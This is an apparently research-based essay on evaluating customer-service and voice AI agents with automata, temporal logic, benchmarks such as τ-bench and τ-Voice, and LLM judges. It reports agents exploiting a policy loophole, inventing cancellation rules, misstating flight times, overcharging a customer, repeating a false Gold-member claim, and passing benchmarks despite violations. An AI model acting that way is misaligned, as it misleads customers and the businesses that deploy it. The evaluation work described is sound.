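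The condition that an applicant for naturalization be "of good character" is a different kind of problem because the act doesn't define good character. The program can't derive it from other facts, so a person has to decide whether the applicant meets the condition. The program can then apply that answer consistently. A labelling function and an automaton divide the work in the same way.

### What a solver can guarantee

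Sergot and colleagues translated their statute by hand, whereas *MANTRA* uses language models to translate and a solver to look for mistakes. A model reads part of a manual and writes a concrete scenario and a list of checks that the agent's log must pass. In one example, an employee requests a monitor that is in stock, so the agent must not create a purchase order. Separately, a model turns the same part of the manual into a "world model", a state-transition system that is supposed to permit exactly the logs that comply with the manual.

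An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then compares the two translations. This kind of program determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, and produces an example if they can. The solver searches for a log that passes every check but violates the world model, and for one that fits the world model but fails a check. If it finds either, one of the translations is too strict or too loose. The system revises them and tries again, and calls on a person only if it can't fix the problem. This method produced 285 tasks in six domains, some based on manuals of more than 50 pages.

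If the searches find nothing, every log up to the chosen length that passes the checks also fits the world model, and no log of that length fits the world model while failing exactly one check. This is a strong guarantee about how the two translations relate to each other, but a much weaker one about how either relates to the manual. The paper doesn't treat the world model as ground truth.

In the airline example, if the checks and the world model both use only the current cabin, they both accept a log with an upgrade followed by a flight change, and the solver reports no conflict. If both use the cabin at purchase, they both reject the log, and the solver again reports no conflict. In either case, the two translations of the policy agree but may still be wrong about what the airline wants.

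If one translation instead uses the current cabin and the other uses the cabin at purchase, the solver would find the log `upgrade`, `change`, which only one of them accepts. This log is valuable because it lets a team ask the airline whether it would allow this specific sequence, rather than raise a vague worry about wording. If the system repairs the conflict automatically, it may choose an answer without anyone asking the airline. A team using this method for real policies should probably save every conflict the solver finds and show the policy's owner those that could be due to the wording.

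A solver could also search for loopholes directly. The evaluator would describe an unwanted outcome, such as a basic economy customer ending up on another flight, and the solver would check whether any permitted sequence of actions leads to it. But the evaluator would need to know which outcomes are unwanted, and that is the information the policy lacks.

### How often do readers disagree?

Thezvi's post also gives anecdotal evidence that models interpret the airline's rules differently. Asked about the case, Claude Opus 4.5 called the decision difficult but leaned toward helping the customer. Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, with Grok the least confident and Gemini the most. The post doesn't report how often each model gave its answer.

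Larger studies have examined the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so that number doesn't estimate how often everyday rules are ambiguous. Companies also train their models on different documents, so part of the variation may come from different rules rather than different readings of the same rule.

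Comparing models from one company partly avoids this problem. In scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, they also violated OpenAI's published specification much more often. Looking for disagreement is an easy way to find passages in the specification that may need attention. But someone still has to read each case, since models can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. Even the judge models that assessed compliance agreed with one another only moderately.

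*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested whether such disagreement can be reduced. A panel of models judged whether responses complied with given rules in 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The judgments became more consistent when the researchers revised ambiguous rules, and also when they added instructions for interpreting them. This suggests that much disagreement comes from wording that people can improve. However, the models can also agree on a reading that the rule's author would reject, particularly if they were trained on similar text.

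### Scoring an agent fairly

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the policy. In the airline case, the loophole behavior disappeared when Anthropic told the model that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification. This remedy is fair if every agent in the comparison gets the new wording before its run. Failing agents under the new wording when they were given only the old one is unfair, because it doesn't measure whether they followed the policy they had.

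Rewording a policy can create new conflicts. A ban on "any path" conflicts with the customer's right to cancel within 24 hours and book again, so the airline has to say which rule takes priority. Adding detail doesn't always help agents. Barres and colleagues replaced the telecom policy with one that spelled out the workflow for each problem. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did slightly better in ordinary conversations but worse when they already had the correct sequence of steps.

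Rewriting also can't fix runs that have already happened. For these, an evaluator can accept several outcomes. In the airline task, the grader would pass an unchanged booking, and would also pass an upgraded and changed one if the customer agreed to the price. This is fair when competent readers disagree about what the policy means. To find out whether they do, the evaluator could show the policy and the request to several experienced airline employees who don't know what any model did. If the employees all agree that the upgrade violates the rule, accepting it would reward a misreading. An evaluator who decides only after seeing a favorite model fail may be biased.

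A final-state check with two accepted outcomes can't distinguish an agent that weighed both readings from one that never noticed the ambiguity. If this difference matters, the evaluator can grade the agent's reasons. In the airline case, a good explanation would cite both clauses, mention the extra cost, and consider why the airline restricts basic economy tickets. The reasoning in Anthropic's announcement doesn't consider why the restriction exists. Grading reasons is fair if all agents know they must give them and the grader credits a good argument for either outcome. An agent can still write a convincing justification for a choice it made on other grounds, so grading reasons works better as a supplement to checking the outcome than as a replacement.

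The remaining option is to reward asking a human. Let $p$ be the probability that the airline would approve the change, $L$ the cost of making a change it wouldn't approve, $R$ the cost of refusing one it would approve, and $c$ the cost of asking. The expected costs are then

$$\text{act: }(1-p)L,\qquad \text{refuse: }pR,\qquad \text{ask: }c$$

With $p=0.6$, $L=\$100$, $R=\$40$ and $c=\$10$, acting costs \$40 on average, refusing costs \$24 and asking costs \$10, so the agent should ask. If $p$ rises to 0.95, the average cost of acting falls to \$5, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should act without taking up a supervisor's time.

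The τ²-bench airline policy lets an agent transfer a customer to a human only if the agent can't handle the request with its own actions, and it makes no exception for doubt about a rule. It would therefore be unfair to penalize an agent for not asking a human about an ambiguous rule. When the expected result is an unchanged booking, a thoughtful transfer, a correct refusal and a confused agent that does nothing also produce the same final bookings, so comparing bookings can't distinguish them. To reward asking, the designers would have to permit it in the policy, record it as a separate event and include enough clear requests that an agent that transfers every customer scores low.

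## How can an evaluation register effects that leave no symbol in the log?

Michelakis and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't measure effects that have no state or action symbol, such as fine timing within a call, continuous control and the quality of a person's experience. They also describe a farm sensor that reports only "watered: yes" or "watered: no". A robot could briefly overwater a plant before the reading changes, and the final state would look the same as if it had watered carefully.

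A log of tool calls shows some of these errors. If the robot calls `water_plant` with 9 liters instead of 4.5, the log records the volume and CORE marks the call as wrong. But if the robot requests 4.5 liters and the valve sticks open for a minute, the log is identical to that of a perfect run.

### Adding symbols

The simplest fix is usually to add a symbol. If the shop worries that its agent promises discounts in the chat, the evaluator can add `promise` to the refund automaton. If the shop forbids all such promises, the table doesn't need to change, because the automaton already flags any symbol without an entry.

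The automaton needs more states when it has to track whether an event has happened. Suppose the shop allows promises as long as the agent enters them in the customer's record before the conversation ends. Every state then needs two versions, one with an unrecorded promise and one without, so six states become twelve. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number again, so tracking five facts would take 192 states. If the facts don't interact, the evaluator can instead run a separate two-state monitor for each fact alongside the original six-state automaton, which takes only 16 states in total.

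Labelling often takes more work than adding the extra states, because the labelling function has to find the promises in the text. Suppose 1% of messages contain a promise, and the function correctly labels 95% of the messages with promises and 95% of those without. In 1,000 messages, it would find nine or ten of the ten promises but also flag about 50 messages without one, so more than four out of five flags would be false.

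A log can even record the passage of time as a symbol. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) describes a method that adds a `tick` to the log whenever a digital clock advances. An ordinary DFA can then count the ticks before a reply, but the times are only approximate. With one tick per second, replies after 1.4 and 2.6 seconds can both come two ticks after the user stops talking. Faster ticks are more accurate but need more states. Even with one-second ticks, a DFA would need about 86,400 states to check that a confirmation arrives within 24 hours.

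### Adding clocks

Alur and Dill instead propose the timed automaton, which has clocks that measure time directly. Each event in the log carries a time stamp. A transition can reset a clock to zero and can require a clock's value to be within a certain range.

For a phone agent that must start its reply within two seconds, two states and one clock $x$ are enough:

- In the state "listening", the symbol `user_stops` sets $x$ to 0 and leads to "waiting".
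- In the state "waiting", the symbol `agent_starts` leads back to "listening" if $x\le 2$.

If the agent starts replying after 2.6 seconds, no transition permits it, so the automaton flags the reply. The evaluator makes "listening" the only accepting state to catch an agent that never replies.

A clock can also run across several steps. If `verify` resets a second clock and `confirm` tests it, the automaton limits how long the whole refund can take, whatever happens in between. Evaluators can write these limits as formulas in metric interval temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL, instead of drawing the automata by hand. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that every formula in this logic has an equivalent timed automaton.

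Alur and Dill prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a nondeterministic timed automaton accepts every possible log, but this doesn't affect an evaluator who only has to check one finished log.

### Measuring the size of a violation

A timed automaton gives the same verdict to a reply that is a hundredth of a second late and one that is a minute late. Signal temporal logic, or STL, can express the difference as a number. It applies temporal logic to quantities that vary over time, such as moisture or delay. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, explain how to compute a robustness score. For the requirement $x<c$, the score is $c-x$. A positive score means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative score means that it violates it, and the size of the score is the distance from the limit. Scores combine by simple rules:

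- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over time.
- "Eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a voice agent replies after 0.8, 1.4 and 2.6 seconds, and the limit is 2 seconds. The margins are 1.2, 0.6 and −0.6. Every reply has to be on time, so the score for the run is

$$\min(1.2,\ 0.6,\ -0.6)=-0.6$$

The run fails because its slowest reply was 0.6 seconds over the limit. The score also shows whether measurement error could have caused the failure. If every recorded delay is off by less than 0.6 seconds, the run would still fail with the correct delays.

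The minimum depends only on the worst moment. An agent that is 0.6 seconds late once gets the same score as one that is 0.6 seconds late every time, so the evaluator should also report the share of late replies, which is one in three here.

Combining rules with different units is harder. If the agent pays a $60 refund under a $100 cap, the margin is $40, which can't be compared with a margin of −0.6 seconds on reply time. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.4 and −0.3. But this treats a reply 30% over its time limit as equal to a refund 30% over its cap, and the shop may not consider them equally bad.

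Donzé and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the number of recorded points. It draws a straight line between neighboring points, so it can miss a brief spike between two readings. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies STL to sequences of timed events, which are closer to an agent's log. It uses robustness scores for evaluation but not directly as training rewards, because the scores depend on the run's history, not just its current state.

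### Timing voice agents

Researchers already measure timing in voice agents. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) lists 27 works that are mainly about timing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures timing and task success in the same conversations. It turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls with a simulated customer who interrupts, coughs and says "mm-hmm". The customer and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond steps, so the clock is tick-based but fine enough for a two-second limit.

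The benchmark reports four measures of conversation:

- Latency averages the time the agent takes to reply and the time it takes to stop talking after an interruption.
- Responsiveness averages the share of customer turns that get a reply and the share of interruptions after which the agent stops within two seconds.
- The interruption rate is the number of times the agent cuts in, as a percentage of customer turns.
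- Selectivity measures how often the agent correctly ignores coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people.

The table shows results for calls with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The companies released these models between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Company | Tasks completed | Latency | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 38% | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |
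| OpenAI | 35% | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| Google | 26% | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |

Task completion alone puts xAI's agent first, although it interrupts customers nearly once per turn. OpenAI's agent replies fastest and interrupts least, but it reacts to almost every cough or "mm-hmm". (The paper's text says that Google has the lowest interruption rate, which its own table contradicts.)

An average can also obscure a long silence. In one retail call with Google's agent, the customer interrupts to say "Jigsaw first." The agent stops talking and stays silent for five seconds, until the customer speaks again. With a two-second limit, the margin is −3 seconds or worse. The benchmark records this as a missing response, not a slow one, so Google's average latency of 1.14 seconds does not reflect it.

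The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a reply. An agent can say "Let me check on that" immediately and take another ten seconds to answer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) measures the time to the first speech, the first tool call and the factual answer separately. In τ-Voice, tool calls return instantly, so the benchmark can't show how an agent handles a wait. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) gives its tools fixed running times of up to 60 seconds and measures how soon the agent announces a result after the tool returns it.

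Choosing the limit on reply delay is a separate problem. *EVA-Bench* (2026) notes that people typically leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns, which none of the voice agents it tested can match. It bases its limits on what current agents achieve and allows more time for turns that involve tool calls. A passing score therefore means the timing is acceptable by 2026 standards for voice agents, though callers may still find it slow. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a clinical voice system, users interrupt more or lose interest when replies are routinely slow. The system's developers concentrate on the slowest 1% to 5% of replies.

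### Adding sensors and asking people

No formula can recover an effect that nobody recorded. On the farm, the evaluator could replace the yes-or-no sensor with a probe that measures moisture as a percentage. If the limit is 40% and the moisture peaks at 46%, the robustness score is −6 percentage points. A probe that takes a reading every ten minutes could still miss a one-minute excess, but a meter that measures total flow through the valve would show that the valve had stuck open. New sensors cost money and have errors of their own. A margin of half a percentage point means little if the probe is accurate only to within two percentage points.

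When the effect missing from the log is a person's experience, the evaluator may have to ask that person. Ray and colleagues don't measure user satisfaction, and they acknowledge that their simulated customers are more patient than real ones. They leave studies with people to future work.

Surveys need more participants than evaluators might expect. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen customers are satisfied, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an agent that satisfies 80% of customers and one that satisfies 85%, the evaluator would need to survey about 900 customers for each agent. Customers who hang up in frustration may also be less likely to answer the survey, which would make the agent look better than it is.

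An evaluation that questions users has to ask about the specific effect it is trying to detect. A satisfaction rating wouldn't reveal that a customer is wrong about when a refund will arrive, and if an effect takes weeks to appear, users have to be asked more than once.

### Repeating the run

In a random environment, an agent may do well once by luck, so Michelakis and colleagues suggest reporting means or quantiles of their scores over repeated runs. A mean can still hide a rare disaster. If a robot floods the field in 5% of runs, its average margin may be well above zero. The evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, because the chance of seeing none is $0.95^{59}\approx 0.05$.

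Even a few repetitions can be informative. Cao and colleagues ran each τ-bench task four times. In the retail domain, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs, solving 92% of the tasks at least once and 58% all four times. If it had the same 79% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly every task at least once but only about 39% all four times ($0.79^4\approx 0.39$). So its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, and a developer should probably start with those.

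### Requests that change nothing

Repetition doesn't help when success doesn't change the environment. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and three universities, points out that many requests, such as "Check the current weather", change no state. For these requests, a final-state check alone would pass an agent that did nothing. CORE would delete the weather call as a harmless read unless the evaluator made it a separate progress step.

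The study divides the expected tool calls into core calls, which directly fulfill the request, and support calls, which only provide information for a core call. Checking the weather is a core call. Searching for a product is a support call when the user wants to add that product to a cart. If $C_i$ is the set of core calls the agent made in turn $i$, $C_i^{*}$ is the expected set and $T$ is the number of turns, then

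$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[C_i=C_i^{*}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two sets match and 0 otherwise. Extra or clumsy support calls do not lower the score as long as the core calls are right.

This fixes the weather example, but an agent can make the right call and still give a wrong answer. In one conversation, a user asked for a meal that takes 20 minutes, and the agent recommended a 46-minute recipe because a sponsored result had confused it. If the search was correct and no later call depended on the choice, the agent would still get full marks under the formula. To catch the mistake, the evaluator has to compare the agent's words with the tool's output.

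### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

Procedure-Aware Evaluation, the method behind the finding of Cao and colleagues that 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes were corrupt, makes this comparison. It sorts an agent's actions into reading information, writing changes and communicating with the user. Four checks then look for contradictions. The examples of failures come from the airline runs:

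| Check | What the evaluator compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | The agent's statements and the tools' output | The flight leaves at 11 PM, but the agent says 5 PM |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements and the written policy | The agent invents a 48-hour period for free cancellation |
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the written policy | The agent changes a destination, which the policy forbids |
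| Execution consistency | The agent's statements and its actions | The customer accepts a transfer to a human, but the agent never makes it |

Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered direct questions. Each of the six checks gives 0 or 1, and the gated score multiplies them by the benchmark's own success score $U$:

$$U'=U\cdot I_{\text{data}}\cdot I_{\text{policy}}\cdot I_{\text{compliance}}\cdot I_{\text{execution}}\cdot I_{\text{wishes}}\cdot I_{\text{questions}}$$

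A single violation turns a success into a failure.

In one case, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent charged $209. The benchmark expected the upgrade, so the run passed. (The paper also says that the agent invented the old fare of $131. But the new fare was $340, and subtracting the $209 charge leaves exactly $131, so that number was probably right.)

In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a "Gold member" when it transferred her to a human colleague. The database didn't change, so this run passed too. The colleague might then have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

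| Model | Retail success | Retail, gated | Airline success | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral beats Kimi on ordinary retail success but falls behind once violations count. Consistency also drops. GPT-5 completed only 24% of retail tasks properly in all four runs, which is the best result of any model in either domain.

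The gated score doesn't include speed, so the method reports duration separately. GPT-5 averaged 124 seconds per retail task, while the other two averaged 29. A company that wanted to use GPT-5 on the phone would have to consider both the score and the duration.

### How reliable are these judgments?

GPT-5 performed all six checks, including those on its own runs. Cao and colleagues tested its judgments in three ways. A program checked the errors involving an unnecessary or forbidden action by looking for anything the agent had done beyond the benchmark's list of expected actions, and confirmed about 90% of them. A manual check of 150 other judgments confirmed 89%. They also examined all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and agreed with its judgment on 124. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's share of corrupt airline successes only from 27% to 25%.

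All three tests started from violations that the judge had reported, so they can't show how many it missed. If GPT-5 was lenient toward its own runs, it would have missed violations that these tests would not detect. People could check for this by reading a sample of the runs that GPT-5 approved.

The automatic test has another weakness, because its lists of expected actions leave out some legitimate ones. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency couldn't cancel or change her ticket, so the agent offered her a new booking, which the policy allows. She accepted, but the user simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The run passed only because the conversation ended early. If the agent had made the booking, the final-state check would have failed it for changing the database.

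Cao and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their method:

- The two policy checks need a written policy, so they can't detect violations of norms that experts follow without writing them down.
- An agent can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which the method doesn't examine.
- The gate treats all violations alike, so an unnecessary transfer counts as much as a $140 overcharge. They suggest weighting violations by risk.

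The method also adds little information about the quality of the customer's experience, the last item on CORE's list. It includes a check for professional, non-dismissive language, but all three models got a perfect score, so the check could not distinguish a helpful manner from a merely polite one.

### Why the rates differ so much

Two other studies of runs on τ²-bench found very different rates of corrupt success. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them, or 83%. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found that 10 of 189 successful airline runs, or about 5%, broke one of its encoded policy rules. It also cites runs by another model, Gemma 4 26B, in which 17 of 98 successes, or about 17%, broke one.

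The two papers differ in both the models and the rules they cover. In *Willful Disobedience*, one common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the system's protocol forbids but most customers would never notice. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* explains that its violation rate is low because a forbidden change to the database often also makes the final-state check fail, so few such runs count as successes. False statements to the customer don't change the database, so they don't make this check fail.

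## Can a language model supply the missing symbols?

A language model can detect from a chat that the agent promised a discount or insulted the caller, which no tool call would record. It is therefore an obvious candidate for a labelling function, but it makes mistakes. The evaluator has to choose which questions to give it and measure how often it gets them wrong. Results so far favor giving it small, concrete questions, using ordinary programs for the rest, and having people grade a sample of its answers.

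### Labels from a model, order from a monitor

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a method called TRAC, in which a language model reads each step of a log and decides which statements from a fixed list, such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly", are true. A program then checks the order of these labels against rules in linear temporal logic.

One of their examples requires a customer service agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before any further conversation. A slightly simpler version forbids discussing the order until the agent has done both:

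$$(\neg\,\text{order}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{greet})\ \wedge\ (\neg\,\text{order}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{id})$$

After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula into what the rest of the log must satisfy, a technique called progression. For $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$, the requirement is met if $q$ is true now. If only $p$ is true, the requirement carries over unchanged, and if neither is true, it becomes false.

| Step | Agent's message | Labels | Remaining requirement |
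|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Good morning, Maria! Lovely to hear from you." | `greet` | $\neg\,\text{order}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{id}$ |
| 2 | "What can I do for you today?" | none | $\neg\,\text{order}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{id}$ |
| 3 | "I see that your kettle arrived broken." | `order` | false |

TRAC reports a violation at step 3, along with the steps at which the formula changed, so a reader can see that the agent never gave its number. An automaton would reach the same verdict, but progression lets the evaluator add or drop a rule without rebuilding anything.

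Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct if the labels are perfect, but their proof doesn't help decide what the labels should be. Suppose the first message had been "Hi Maria, agent 4471 here." The log would pass if the model labeled this a warm greeting and fail at step 3 if it didn't.

### Small labellers against large judges

The auditing experiments used logs from three simulated environments, in which agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or did a science experiment. The truck environment had 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In the kitchen, agents had to examine every item immediately after picking it up. For comparison, judge models read the whole log and a plain-language version of the rules, then tried to find every violation.

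TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and even with small labelling models it matched or beat much larger models working alone as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help them. Their main difficulty was therefore reasoning about order, since they no longer had to recognize the events. The table shows how accurately four of the models labelled individual statements:

| Labelling model | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
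|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

These figures probably overstate how well the models would label a customer conversation, because the statements concerned concrete actions and objects, with nothing as debatable as "warmly". The test also couldn't detect a formula that misstated a rule, because the reference verdicts came from TRAC's own monitor, running on perfect labels.

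A second set of experiments tested only whether models could track the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues generated logs of random events, such as "a red oval alongside a deer", and asked models whether one event occurred at some point after another. As the gap between the two events grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, smaller models' accuracy began to fall at around 10 steps and ended close to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate on this simple rule but became less accurate on a complex one with 16 alternative sequences. Similarly, as the number of rules increased from 1 to 20, smaller models got worse even on simple rules, and the strongest got worse on complex ones.

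The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. A current model that can write and run a short script might check the order of events without TRAC, but a program would still be doing the checking.

Someone also has to turn the rule into a formula. The instruction "first go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" leaves unclear whether a visit to B before A is allowed. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had four language-model generators translate short instructions (nine words on average) and entries from Virginia's driving laws (273 words on average) into formulas. All four formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the short instructions but only 25% of the laws. For long rules, the formula may therefore need as much checking as the labels.

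### How labelling errors reach the verdict

With 95% accuracy and independent errors, as assumed earlier, a labeller gets every step of a 20-step log right only about 36% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would need to be 99.7% accurate at each step. Errors usually affect short rules less, but some short rules are fragile too. Suppose the shop forbids any promise about delivery dates, and the labeller wrongly finds one in 5% of innocent messages. It will flag 64% of innocent 20-message chats, because a single false label is enough to break the rule. Errors affect the greeting rule less, because labels stop mattering once the agent has met both requirements or broken one.

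The labeller's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it always labels "no problem" as a promise, its errors will cluster in the logs of agents that often use that phrase. More logs will be error-free than calculated, but one agent may look much worse than another because of its vocabulary.

### Inferring the database

Language models can also supply missing states. A final-state check normally needs a working database, which takes a lot of programming. AppWorld, a simulated world of apps for testing agents, needed about 100,000 lines of code. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model infer what the database would contain, a method they call proxy state-based evaluation.

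Each scenario lists the customer's goal, the relevant facts, the expected final state and the agent's expected behavior. For example, if a customer with a valid funding source wants to add $100 to an account, the expected final balance is $100 higher. Language models play both the customer and the tools. After each tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the log so far and infers the current state. It records a change only if the tool reported success. At the end, a judge model compares the inferred state and the conversation with the scenario.

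Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, report more than 90% agreement between judge models and human experts. This seems to be an average over three kinds of judgment. Agreement was 94.7% on whether the simulated tools had invented information, and the same for the simulated customer. But it was 82.7% on whether the agent achieved the goal, which is the judgment that determines the score. (The paper describes these figures as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, but no whole number out of 50 gives 82.7%. It would fit 124 of 150 pairwise comparisons, in which case all three agreed on only 37 conversations, or 74%.)

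Human annotators also checked 50 intermediate states and found 92% of them correct. An error in one of these states can affect the rest of the run, because the simulated tools use the inferred state to respond to the agent's next request. The tracker rereads the whole log each time, which should limit how far errors accumulate.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and GPT-5 running the simulators, all five tested agents scored between 5 and 12 points lower than in the original setup, but their ranking stayed the same. The method therefore seems better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one will succeed. It also can't recover effects that were never logged, such as the farm robot's stuck valve.

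### Doing without a judge

*GroundEval* takes the opposite approach. The evaluator specifies which records the agent may use and where it has to look, and a program checks the agent's tool calls and structured answer. In one test, the agent had to determine whether anyone had created a certain document on a given day. It answered no without opening the document, which existed. The program scored the answer 0.000, while two judge models scored the response 0.85 and 0.90.

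The judges saw only the question and the agent's written response, without the log or the correct answer. The comparison therefore shows how convincing an unsupported answer can look, but not how the judges would perform with the same evidence. Once the evaluator has listed the documents an agent must open, there is little reason to ask a language model whether the agent opened them.

*GroundEval* deliberately excludes style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality, so it can't assess whether a greeting was warm, a negotiator's argument was convincing, or a design reviewer's objection was good. Even within its scope, a repeatable score can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered the same 96 questions with and without access to the documents, and did worse with access on two of the three question types. Its score fell from 0.49 without access to 0.36 with it when it had to determine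 whether something was missing, and from 0.22 to 0.06 on cause and effect. The paper suggests that clues in the wording helped the model when it had no documents.

### How well do judges agree with experts?

When a question needs a language model as a judge, people also need to check the judge's verdicts. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), an early comparison of judges on web agent logs, found none with a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks often rejected successful runs, recognizing only 55.9% of them.

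More recent figures are higher, particularly for narrow criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge agreed with human graders on 95.7% of criteria. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. However, only one person graded each log, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

How researchers count unclear cases also matters. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 but treats ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which three experts label 100 logs with all the information the judge received but without seeing its verdicts.

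Disagreement among human graders limits what such studies can establish. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on average about 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), people graded several aspects of agents' logs, and their agreement was only about 70% on one set and 67% on another.

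A judge can also be biased in one direction or toward certain agents. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the main judge was too lenient in 79 of its 148 disagreements with people and too strict in 69, so its errors largely canceled out in the average. But one of five alternative judges, unlike the others, erred mainly by rejecting good work. The researchers also tested whether judges favor their own model family. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own family did. This is consistent with favoritism, but 32 runs are too few to establish it.

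### Correcting the pass rate

Even an unreliable judge can be useful if the evaluator knows its error rates. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of good runs that it passes, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of bad runs that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's expected pass rate is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for faulty tests:

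$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 70% of runs, and a human-graded sample shows a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.70+0.80-1}{0.95+0.80-1}=\frac{0.50}{0.75}\approx 0.67$$

This means that about 667 of 1,000 runs are good and 333 are bad. The judge passes 633 of the good runs and 67 of the bad ones, which gives the observed 700. This judge overstates the pass rate of any agent whose true rate is below 80% and understates it above that.

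The human sample has to reveal both error rates, so it isn't enough to check only the violations a judge reports, as Cao and colleagues did with GPT-5.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If people graded 100 good and 100 bad runs to estimate the error rates above, the corrected 67% has a margin of six to seven percentage points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 70% with a margin of about three points, an interval that excludes 67%.

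Having people grade 200 randomly chosen runs, without a judge, would give about the same margin of six to seven points. Judging more runs would reduce the margin only to about five points, because the error rates would remain uncertain. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and found that none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

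### A more general correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also works for scores that aren't simply pass or fail. It takes the judge's average over all runs and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades in a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 70% of all runs. In a sample of 200, people pass 67% and the judge passes 70.5%. The estimate is

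$$0.70+(0.67-0.705)=0.665$$

A later version, PPI++, weights the judge by how informative it is. With a useless judge, the estimate falls back to the human average.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these methods on real data. For some combinations of judge and model, intervals from uncorrected scores did not contain the true value in any of 1,000 random splits of the data. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were nearly useless because they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals from prediction-powered inference were 0.35 to 0.44 wide.

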